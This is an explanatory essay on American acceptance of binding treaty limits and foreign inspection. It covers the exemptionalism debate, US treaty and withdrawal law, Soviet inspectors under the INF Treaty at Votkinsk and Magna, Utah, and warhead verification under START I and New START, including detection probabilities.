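# When the United States accepted binding limits and outside inspection

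## What it means for a powerful state to be bound

The United States belongs to thousands of international agreements, most of which deal with routine business such as mail, trade or the use of military bases. A few limit the weapons it may own, let foreign inspectors into its bases and factories, or give an outside tribunal the power to rule against it. The best-known examples are the nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia, the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, and the dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of global trade. Some of these arrangements still operate, but others have ended, most recently New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. This history is useful today because a treaty limiting advanced AI would probably require the United States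 to let outsiders check what happens inside American companies.

### The exemptionalism claim

One influential view holds that these cases are unusual for the United States. In *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights*, Michael Ignatieff describes what he calls exemptionalism, in which the United States supports international rules for others while seeking exemption from them for itself. It helped negotiate the statute of the International Criminal Court and signed it, then withdrew the signature under a new president and pressed allies to promise never to hand Americans over. It joined the talks on banning land mines but wanted an exception for the Korean Peninsula. It ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights but opted out of the ban on executing juveniles. The realist explanation, one of four Ignatieff sets out, is that very powerful countries get exemptions because nobody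 can refuse them. On this account, rules that restrain a strong state benefit its weaker neighbors, mostly at its own expense. In *American Exceptionalism, Exemptionalism, and Global Governance*, John Ruggie attributes the resistance to Congress, whose members have justified it as protecting the Constitution from outside interference. For example, the Senate made clear that it would not ratify international inspections under the ban on biological weapons, and opponents warned of unreasonable searches. In *Foreword on American Exceptionalism*, the legal scholar Harold Koh instead distinguishes four kinds of exceptionalism and considers double standards the most dangerous.

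A counterexample to this claim has to be an agreement that put comparable limits on the United States and on others, that let outsiders see whether the United States was complying, and that it kept even when it would have preferred not to. A good record of compliance is not enough, because Ignatieff grants that the United States keeps its treaties about as well as other democracies do. He objects mostly to the terms on which it joins treaties and to its staying out of others. If the realist version of the claim is right, states should become less willing to accept constraint as their power rises, so an acceptance from a period of American dominance is stronger evidence against it than one from a period of rough equality. Several such cases would count against reading the claim as describing a fixed trait of the country, but they would not refute it as a description of human rights policy,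 which is what Ignatieff mainly meant it to describe.

### Three tests

Washington's perfect compliance with a rule means very little unless the rule forbade something Washington wanted to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds few in either place. But orchestras choose their own programs, and hers may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. States may therefore comply because they join only agreements they would have kept anyway, which is known as the selection effect.

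Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's depth instead, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without the treaty. Nobody can observe depth directly, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend in the years before, and they admit that both estimates are crude. Some cases are still easy to judge. A treaty that caps missiles at a number the Pentagon never meant to reach has no depth for the United States, even if inspectors report full compliance.

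If outsiders cannot check whether a government is keeping a promise, there is no evidence either way, and the promise does less to restrain the government. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that a government that expects discovery has less to gain from cheating, whether or not anyone would punish it. Downs and colleagues, who attacked the Chayeses' optimism about compliance, disagree with them about enforcement. The Chayeses trace most violations to vague treaty language, weak administration and changed circumstances, and would treat violations as problems for the parties to solve together. Downs and colleagues reply that this works for shallow treaties, but that there is little evidence it works for deep ones.

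Did the United States comply when compliance was costly? Downs and colleagues have a simple model of why this is the hard part. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. In any one round, each would do better by cheating while the other keeps its word. The threat that holds them to the deal is that the other side will drop the agreement for some number of rounds. Write G for the one-time gain from cheating, L for what a country loses in each round without the agreement, and δ for the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. Cheating does not pay as long as

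G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ),

where T is the number of rounds of punishment. The model sets δ at 0.95, so even permanent punishment costs a cheater at most 19 times L. As the promised cut gets larger, G grows faster than L. With the numbers Downs and colleagues chose, two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, and no punishment of any length can protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on their assumptions. The general lesson is that deep agreements need a heavier penalty behind them, so a state that keeps one is either facing such a penalty or has some other reason to hold on.

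The third test differs from the first because the burden a rule imposes can change after signing. A limit that matched American plans in one decade may block a weapon the military badly wants in the next. A trade rule may impose no burden until a panel applies it to an industry with political support in Congress.

### How the United States takes on an obligation

American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers, who apply it to any binding agreement between states. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for Congress, explains that in American usage the word generally means an agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the Senate consent. The executive branch negotiates and signs the text before the Senate votes. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must agree, so 34 can block a treaty.

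Senators can also attach conditions. A reservation changes the United States' obligations, an understanding explains how it interprets a passage, and a declaration states a position on a related matter. The president must accept the conditions or abandon the treaty. This gives a minority of senators a good deal of leverage and is one way exemptions get into agreements the United States joins. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and only with 28 conditions attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

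Commentators estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country just as firmly under international law but don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Some rest on an ordinary law passed by both houses of Congress, which is how the United States joined the WTO. Others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement based on the president's own powers, which concerned Iranian assets in the United States, partly because Congress had long tolerated presidents settling claims this way. No court has specified which subjects require a treaty. Presidents also make political commitments, which have no legal force. When New START ended, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for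 six months. If the report was right, the deal was a political commitment, and abandoning it would have broken no law.

A treaty that binds the United States internationally is not automatically enforceable in American courts. Judges can directly apply some provisions, which lawyers call self-executing, but the rest need a statute from Congress first. Lower courts have put provisions that spend money in the second group, and have suggested that provisions that create crimes belong there too, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. The need for a statute does not change what the United States owes other countries. If a treaty requires legislation and Congress fails to pass it, Mulligan writes, the United States may be in default. The chemical weapons treaty took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998.

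Congress can also undo a treaty's domestic effect later by passing a conflicting statute, because judges apply the statute over an older self-executing treaty. The American Society of International Law points out in *International Agreements and U.S. Law* that this puts the country in breach toward its treaty partners, so judges try hard to read the two as consistent. The president has less power over a treaty's domestic effect. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make a state court give effect to a treaty obligation that Congress had not written into law. A president may therefore want to comply with a treaty but lack the power to do so.

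Leaving a treaty is much easier for the United States than joining one, because joining can take the votes of 67 senators, while in practice a president can withdraw alone. The Constitution does not mention leaving treaties. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by statute, and through the 19th century presidents and Congress shared the power. In the 20th century presidents began to act alone, and this became normal. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending the defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who was right. Lower courts later dismissed similar suits, including one over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defenses. Congress had required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Treaty on Open Skies, an agreement on surveillance flights, but in 2020 the Justice Department's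 Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional because only the president may decide to leave. That opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, though no court has stopped such a withdrawal.

### Inspectors and judges

Outside scrutiny of a state takes two main forms, inspection and remote monitoring. Inspection is part of verification, the process of gathering evidence and judging whether a party is keeping an agreement. Verification usually starts with each government declaring what it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites to count, measure and compare. This catches false entries but misses anything the government left off the list, so some treaties add challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. The chemical weapons treaty provides for both kinds of inspection, with the closest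 monitoring at declared weapons sites and routine or random visits to ordinary chemical plants. Governments also watch one another with satellites and other remote sensors, which arms control specialists call national technical means. Satellites can count missile silos but are much worse at showing what is inside a building, which is the main reason for on-site inspection.

Inspectors mostly establish facts, and governments then decide what to do about them. In adjudication, a court, trade panel or arbitral tribunal hears a complaint and decides whether the state broke a rule. A state has to appear before an international court only if it has agreed to, so the timing of its consent matters. If it consents case by case, it can avoid every case it expects to lose. Under compulsory jurisdiction, it consents in advance, and other states can then sue it over disputes it would have preferred to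 keep out of court.

The WTO works the second way, largely because Washington asked for it. Brewster and Chilton recount in *Supplying Compliance* that under the older trade system, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. Frustrated American officials began imposing sanctions on their own judgment, which angered Europe and Japan. In the compromise, the United States got mandatory hearings on strict timelines, and the others got a ban on unilateral sanctions. Members of Congress noticed that the new system would apply to them as well and accepted it as part of a larger trade package. On Brewster and Chilton's reading, a losing government can still keep its policy if it accepts the retaliation that the WTO authorizes. The third test therefore depends on what the United States did when it had to choose between accepting retaliation and changing its law.

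### Breach, withdrawal and expiry

Leaving a treaty is different from breaching it, though people often describe both as the United States "breaking" a treaty. A breach violates a rule that still applies, and the obligation survives it. Ignatieff's examples include Texas and Virginia executing foreign nationals who had not had the consular access that a treaty guaranteed them, even though their governments had asked for stays. A lawful withdrawal uses an exit that the parties agreed on beforehand. Arms control treaties typically let a party leave if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give a few months' notice and follow the rules until the notice period ends.

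A treaty with an end date, such as New START, can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant marked six months without New START on August 5, 2026, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A month before the treaty lapsed, President Trump told New York Times reporters, "If it expires, it expires," and promised a better agreement that would include China, in an interview reprinted by The Irish Times as *‘I don’t need international law’* (2026). DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that no talks on a replacement had begun by late September.

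Withdrawing from an agreement or letting it expire doesn't violate it, but both matter for the third test. A government that leaves whenever a rule becomes burdensome could never break one and still never have made a real sacrifice to comply. It also matters whether the government left because the other side cheated or because the limit became inconvenient.

Exits have become more common lately. On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government out of 66 international bodies and agreements, in a memorandum the Federal Register printed as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). One was the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The list did not include the WTO, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the International Court of Justice (the World Court), or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),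 which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Trump said he was still reviewing further findings.

| Arrangement | US approval | Outside scrutiny | In force for the US, December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (limits on battleships) | 1922 | None beyond exchange of data on ships | No; expired 1936 |
| General acceptance of World Court jurisdiction | 1946 | Adjudication | No; US ended it in 1986 |
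| IAEA safeguards on civilian nuclear plants | 1980 | Inspection | Yes; not on the January 2026 exit list |
| Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | 1981 | Adjudication | Probably; its founding accords set no end date |
| INF Treaty (ban on medium-range ground-launched missiles) | 1988 | Inspection, including resident inspectors | No; US withdrew 2019 |
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 1992 | Inspection | No; expired 2009 |
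| Treaty on Open Skies | 1993 | Foreign surveillance flights | No; US withdrew 2020 |
| WTO dispute settlement | 1994 | Adjudication | Yes; not on the exit list, but appeals stalled in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Inspection | Yes; not on the exit list |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2010 | Inspection | No; expired February 5, 2026 |

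## Soviet inspectors at American missile sites under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let Soviet officers inspect American missile bases and live for years beside an American rocket plant. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on December 8, 1987, and it took effect the following June. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and to stop making and flight-testing them. The ban covered ballistic and cruise missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty did not require the two sides to destroy the nuclear devices, which they removed before destroying each missile.

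The dispute behind the treaty began in 1977, when the Soviet Union started deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometers. In 1979 NATO decided to base new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. It planned to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles, and in July 1987 Gorbachev agreed.

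The United States was still deploying its missiles when it agreed to scrap them, so the treaty was less shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues than it may look, given that Washington had proposed the ban and Moscow had to destroy more than twice as many missiles. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, conceded in August 1987 that the United States would be giving up weapons that could hit the Soviet Union, though he saw no significant military loss (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *In Focus*, 1987). Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the talks. The inspections were a bigger departure from past American practice than the ban.

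### Five kinds of inspection

Before inspections began, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, with photographs and site diagrams. In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Pentagon to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to check the Soviet list and escort the Soviet teams checking the American one. In *The INF Treaty*, the agency's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, described the five kinds of inspection it had to handle.

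Baseline inspections in July and August 1988 checked the declared lists. A Soviet team of up to ten people flew to an agreed entry point and only then named the site it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspectors had up to 24 hours to compare what they found with what the United States had declared. They could look into any building, shed or vehicle big enough to hold a banned item. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces a count of 31 Soviet inspections at American sites in the United States and Western Europe, and 114 American inspections in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. American teams made more inspections because the Soviet program was larger, with about 130 sites to the Americans' 31.

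Each side took intrusive measurements of the other's missiles. Soviet officers at first told the Americans that an SS-20 was too unstable to leave its canister, the sealed tube it traveled in. Eventually they took one out, separated its two stages and let the Americans measure and weigh them. A Soviet team measured the Pershings and the American cruise missiles.

During elimination inspections, inspectors watched the destruction of each missile. The Army bolted Pershing motors to a stand, burned off the fuel, crushed the casings and buried what was left. The Air Force drained the fuel from its cruise missiles and sawed them in half, usually working around the clock over a weekend while Soviet inspectors watched. The first American elimination took place in September 1988 and the last on May 6, 1991, both at the Longhorn ammunition plant in Texas (Willford 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site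 Inspection Agency*). By then the United States had destroyed 846 missiles: 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 older Pershing IAs. The Soviet Union finished six days later, having destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s.

After a country removed the missiles and the equipment specific to them from a base, inspectors made a closeout visit to confirm that the base could no longer support those missiles. The country could then use the base for another military purpose.

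Short-notice inspections guarded against either side bringing the missiles back. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The inspecting side alone chose each site, but only from the lists the two sides had exchanged. Soviet negotiators had resisted short notice and wanted more time to prepare a site. Yet by June 1994 Moscow and Washington had each made 105 of these inspections, the most the quota allowed in the first six years.

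The fifth kind, portal monitoring, is a permanent watch by resident inspectors over everything that leaves a factory's gates. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives these totals through June 1994:

| Type of inspection | Soviet or Russian, at American sites | American, at Soviet or former Soviet sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 34 | 117 |
| Elimination | 109 | 137 |
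| Closeout | 27 | 100 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Portal monitoring | 279 | 290 |
| Total | 554 | 749 |

The baseline figures are three higher on each side than in the earlier count. The portal figures are hard to compare with the others because teams were stationed at the two factories continuously.

### Votkinsk and Magna

Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and check what came out, but not enter. Joseph Harahan, the agency's historian, writes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that neither country had ever accepted such monitoring of an arms factory.

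The American team went to Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. The plant there had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimeters. Inspectors therefore had to check that no SS-20 left the plant inside a slightly larger SS-25, as The Moscow Times (2012) explained.

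Sensors in the ground set off an alarm whenever a vehicle left. An infrared device traced the outline of whatever came out, so the Americans could compare it with the known dimensions of an SS-20. They stopped each missile railcar, measured it, went inside and measured the canister. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look at the missile. The treaty also let them X-ray the railcars, which the American government had counted on from the start. But the X-ray machine needed Soviet approval, a special building and safety tests, and it was still not running in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect. Harahan writes that the government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until the machine was running. Lajoie admitted that the Soviets would probably not choose to cheat at a plant with 30 Americans stationed outside.

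No American plant posed the same problem, because the United States made no permitted missile that looked like a banned one. For reciprocity, the treaty still gave Moscow the right to a monitoring portal at one plant that had formerly produced banned missiles. The two governments settled on Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, outside Salt Lake City. The private factory had made Pershing II rocket motors until June 1987 and still made motors for other missiles. The right to monitor it depended on missile assembly at Votkinsk. If, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a lookalike missile, both sides would lose their portals.

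Hercules put a double fence two miles long around 185 acres of its site. Any vehicle big enough to carry the first stage of a Pershing II had to leave by a single road past the Soviet post, and Soviet inspectors also watched two smaller exits. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week. American officials had to declare the large ones, and the inspectors then used a tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across. The inspectors also had the right to weigh vehicles and install an imaging system, but the Soviet Union chose not to install one.

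Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived with the first Soviet team on July 2, 1988, and delayed work until July 5 because of the American holiday. The inspectors gave talks to clubs and community groups around Salt Lake City, always with American escorts, but were not allowed to visit private homes.

The Soviet inspection post at Magna, Utah, is better evidence against the exemptionalism claim than the missile ban is. Checking the ban required an American post at Votkinsk, but the same reason did not apply to a Soviet post in Utah. Washington accepted the Utah post in exchange for access to the Soviet plant, and a private company had to accommodate it.

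### The demand for inspections anywhere

Washington had originally asked for much more. In March 1987 its negotiators proposed challenge inspections of any suspect site, with no right of refusal. They also wanted about 200 resident inspectors on each side, at six to 14 facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. An official told the paper that the Soviets could in principle demand to see CIA headquarters, but that the United States would then ask to see the KGB's. Few American officials expected the Kremlin to accept the whole package.

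In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz checks that went beyond what Washington was ready for. The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal. But according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the draft treaty the Soviets presented in Geneva on April 27 left out inspections of suspect sites, and Soviet negotiators could not explain key parts of their own position. The draft did ask for access to American bases in third countries and to private factories, which was more than Washington wanted to give. The agency was writing for senators about to consider the treaty, so it had some reason to emphasize Soviet hesitation, but its description of the draft is specific.

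In late August the Reagan administration dropped continuous inspection of factories from its proposal and sharply limited visits to suspect sites. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reports two reasons that officials gave. The main one was that American intelligence agencies and European allies did not want Soviet inspectors at sensitive Western sites. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy demanded a ban on visits wherever the Soviets might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany worried about their own bases near American missile sites. The secondary reason was that Gorbachev had agreed in July to a worldwide ban on the missiles, which would make a hidden missile force harder to maintain.

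People in the Pentagon shared the agencies' fears. One official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin-Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall." Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, said nobody had thought seriously about what Soviet inspections would mean for American facilities. Some hard-liners had liked the strict proposal because they expected it to make Moscow reject a treaty. Senator Dale Bumpers argued that Soviet inspectors could not legally enter private plants until Congress passed a new law. Security was a major concern at Hercules, which did have to receive inspectors, and all employees and senior managers had to take security training. Harahan records that Lajoie praised the company's cooperation after a difficult start.

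The charge that Washington retreated from its own demand once Moscow seemed likely to agree is therefore mostly right. In public the administration justified the change by pointing to the worldwide ban on the missiles, and that argument had some force. Washington had made its original demand when each side expected to keep 100 warheads on such missiles, and a total ban is easier to check than a limit, because any missile found is a violation. But Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, openly gave another reason in a December 1987 speech, filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections anytime and anywhere could offer hope of a guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden a missile, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right in America was not in the country's interests. He thought the risk of hidden missiles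 acceptable, because the Soviets could not test them or train troops to use them without the United States noticing.

The retreat also nearly lost the United States the chance to monitor the plant at Votkinsk. Carlucci had told reporters in early August that the SS-20 and SS-25 seemed to come from the same plant, yet the administration dropped its demand for factory monitoring a few weeks later. The Soviets revived the idea in October, when they disclosed that the first stages of the two missiles looked alike and offered portal monitoring at Votkinsk. Lajoie later said that the American side in particular had insisted on portal monitoring, which was true in March but not in August.

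The United States let Soviet inspectors visit sites on an agreed list but refused to let them add to it. This was not exemptionalism in Ignatieff's sense, because the United States gave up the same right over Soviet sites. The refusal does suggest a limit on what it would accept, even in a treaty it badly wanted.

### Violation and withdrawal

The inspection rights expired in 2001, after 13 years, but the ban continued. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, within a few years of the expiration. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the evidence that the director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, made public in 2018. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, which the treaty allowed for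 a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile land launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but Coats said that together they let Russia develop a missile that could fly the banned distance from a mobile ground launcher.

The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013. In 2014 it published a finding that Russia had violated the treaty, which the State Department repeated every year through 2018. The two governments took their complaints to the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017 without result. Russia denied the violation. After Washington released the missile's name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said it was an upgraded version of a shorter-range one and had flown less than 480 kilometers in a test at its maximum range. Russia's countercharges included its suspicion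 that American Mk-41 launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

By January 2019 neither side had any right under the treaty to send inspectors. That month Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly the banned distance, if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not be converted. The Americans refused and said Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Eight days later Russia displayed the missile's canister anyway. American and NATO officials stayed away, and the Americans argued that a canister on display could not show how far the missile flew.

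President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian noncompliance as a key factor. The United States gave formal notice on February 2, 2019, both governments suspended the treaty that day, and it ended on August 2. The United States had stayed in for five years after first publishing its finding of a Russian violation. That counts under the third test, but perhaps not very much, because Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. In December 2017 the Pentagon began research on its own ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the work stayed within its limits.

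## Counting nuclear warheads under START I and New START

START I and New START capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia aim at each other, whereas the INF Treaty banned the weapons it covered. Inspectors therefore had to check how many weapons each side had. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, and it was in force from 1994 to December 2009. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it was in force from February 5, 2011, to February 5, 2026. The 2002 Moscow Treaty capped deployed warheads at 2,200 but had no verification measures, so neither side could inspect the other's long-range forces during the 14 months between START I and New START.

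### Attributed and actual warheads

Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. START I therefore attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, generally the most that the type had carried in flight tests. If a country tested a missile with eight warheads and later deployed it with four, the missile still counted as eight. Inspectors could look at the warheads on a missile, but only to confirm that there were no more than the attributed number.

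START I's counting method made the official totals far too high. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), the United States had more than 5,900 warheads by the treaty's count in July 2009, when START I data were last exchanged, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200.

Attribution also depended on telemetry, the data that a missile radios back during a test flight. Telemetry helped show how many warheads a missile type had carried and whether a test involved a new type that START I banned, so each side shared nearly all of it. New START counted the warheads on each missile and allowed new types, so it did not need telemetry. The two governments still exchanged a small amount to build confidence.

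| | START I | New START |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warhead limit | 6,000, by attribution | 1,550, by actual count on missiles |
| Limit on launchers and bombers | 1,600 | 800, of which 700 deployed |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites for American inspectors to cover | About 70 | 35 |
| Telemetry | All flight tests, with limited exceptions | Up to five tests a year on each side |
| Missile plant at Votkinsk | Resident American inspectors | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |

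Five months before the Senate voted on New START, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the drop from 28 inspections under START I to 18 under the new treaty was not a retreat. Ten of the 18 each did work that had taken two visits under START I, which makes the total equivalent to 28, and Russia had closed many of its old sites. This argument is convincing for the bases, but the end of the permanent American watch at the Votkinsk plant was a real loss. The George W. Bush administration had agreed to end it, and Russia refused when the Obama administration tried to get it back.

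### How the parts of New START fit together

From February 2018, New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead, even though it could carry 16 to 20. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that negotiators settled on an arbitrary number because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count. Warheads in storage did not count toward the limit.

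Twice a year each government gave the other a database of its forces, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and each government had to notify the other whenever a missile moved or went in or out of service. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk, and then report its arrival, so that American satellites could follow it.

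Inspections tested whether the declared data were true. Under New START, each side could make ten Type One inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight Type Two inspections at places, such as storage sites, that held only non-deployed weapons. Cheating was difficult because, to hide an extra missile, Russia would have had to move it out of the factory without notifying the United States, keep it out of sight of satellites, and prevent inspectors from ever finding it, since its number would be missing from the database.

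New START did not limit American missile defenses, but both sides agreed not to convert silos for long-range missiles into silos for defensive interceptors, or the reverse. The ban exempted five silos that the United States had already converted at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The treaty gave Russian inspectors no right to look inside interceptor silos, and they had no reason to, because those silos could not lawfully hold long-range missiles.

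### A Russian inspection at an American missile base

Russian inspectors and their aircrews held American visas in advance, and their planes had standing clearance to enter the country, so a team could come at short notice. Russia notified the United States before sending a team, which arrived knowing from the latest database how many missiles and warheads the base was supposed to have.

At the base, the inspectors checked the missiles and launchers against the data. The American hosts also had to declare how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile there. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. Each holds only one warhead, so counting the shells gives the number of warheads. The Russians chose a missile only after this declaration, so the hosts had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors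 would open.

The Americans could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design. But each one needed its own cover, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* notes, so that a single sheet could not conceal an extra warhead. The inspectors counted the covered shapes at the top of the missile and compared the total with the declared number. The covers are a simple case of managed access, meaning rules that let inspectors check what they need to while the host shields unrelated secrets.

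It was also hard to lie about one missile without contradicting other records. If the hosts admitted during a visit that some missiles carried more warheads than usual, the total for the base would no longer match the database unless a recent change explained the difference.

### The chance of catching a cheater

Inspectors could count the warheads on only one missile per inspection, so each side could check at most ten missiles a year. Even a sample this small can be quite effective against large-scale cheating.

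Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. The other side checks ten at random. The chance that the first is honest is 360 out of 400. If it is, 359 of the remaining 399 are honest, and so on. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is whatever is left after multiplying the ten chances together:

P = 1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × … × 351/391) ≈ 0.66

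For N missiles, of which K are overloaded, and n checks, the general formula is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the cheating continues and inspectors take a fresh sample the next year, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 88 percent. With only four overloaded missiles, on the other hand, the chance in a single year is about 10 percent. The system is therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones, which is roughly what a military planner would want. Even the 40 missiles, with one extra warhead each, would add less than 3 percent to a force of 1,550 warheads.

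Inspectors picked a base and then a missile there, rather than drawing at random from the whole force. Missiles on submarines at sea were therefore out of reach, and a visit to a bomber base counted as one of the ten inspections without checking a missile. A cheater could put extra warheads where inspectors were least likely to go, though inspectors with good intelligence could choose better than chance. The formula also assumes that inspectors will recognize an overloaded missile whenever they look at one.

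It also doesn't show how a government should respond to a discovery. The treaty capped the total number of warheads, not the number on any one missile, so an extra warhead on a missile would prove that the declaration was false but not necessarily that the limit had been breached. The first explanation would probably be a clerical error. Whether a 66 percent chance of discovery deters a government depends on the penalty, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. A government that expects to lose the whole treaty if caught may be deterred by a much smaller chance.

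### What the treaty cost the United States

By early 2020 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020). Four of the inspections took place in 2020, which leaves 324 in the first nine years. Each side was allowed 18 a year, so both must have used every inspection, and Russian teams must have inspected American sites 162 times. A State Department tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012), shows that by mid-October 2012, with less than four months left in the treaty year, Russia had used 12 of its 18 inspections and the United States 14.

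The limits were the same for both countries, but at first they required more of the United States. Figures from the Federation of American Scientists imply that in February 2011 the United States had about 1,800 deployed warheads and 882 deployed missiles and bombers, both above the future limits. Russia had 1,537 and 521, both below them. Russia's warhead count then rose to nearly 1,800 in 2016, which was legal because the limits had not yet taken effect. To meet the warhead limit, Russia then had to make cuts too, and its count fell to 1,444 by February 2018.

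To meet New START's limits, the Pentagon announced in 2014 that it would take nuclear weapons off 30 B-52 bombers, empty 50 of its 450 missile silos and disable four missile tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines. The estimated cost was $300 million. By the standard of depth, these changes were real but moderate. The United States was already well under the Moscow Treaty's ceiling in 2011 and might have cut somewhat further anyway. Jeffrey Lewis said in his podcast with Aaron Stein that the submarine work was also fairly easy to undo. The United States still had about 3,800 warheads in its stockpile in 2020, of which 1,373 counted under the treaty.

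Staying in the treaty became politically harder. In May 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, the House of Representatives voted to block money for carrying out the treaty until Russia complied with its other commitments. In 2017, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President Trump called it a "bad deal" and "one-sided." His administration still met all three limits on time in February 2018 and continued to receive Russian inspectors, even while it was leaving the INF Treaty over a Russian violation. For the third test, this period is better evidence than the years when the treaty faced little opposition in Washington.

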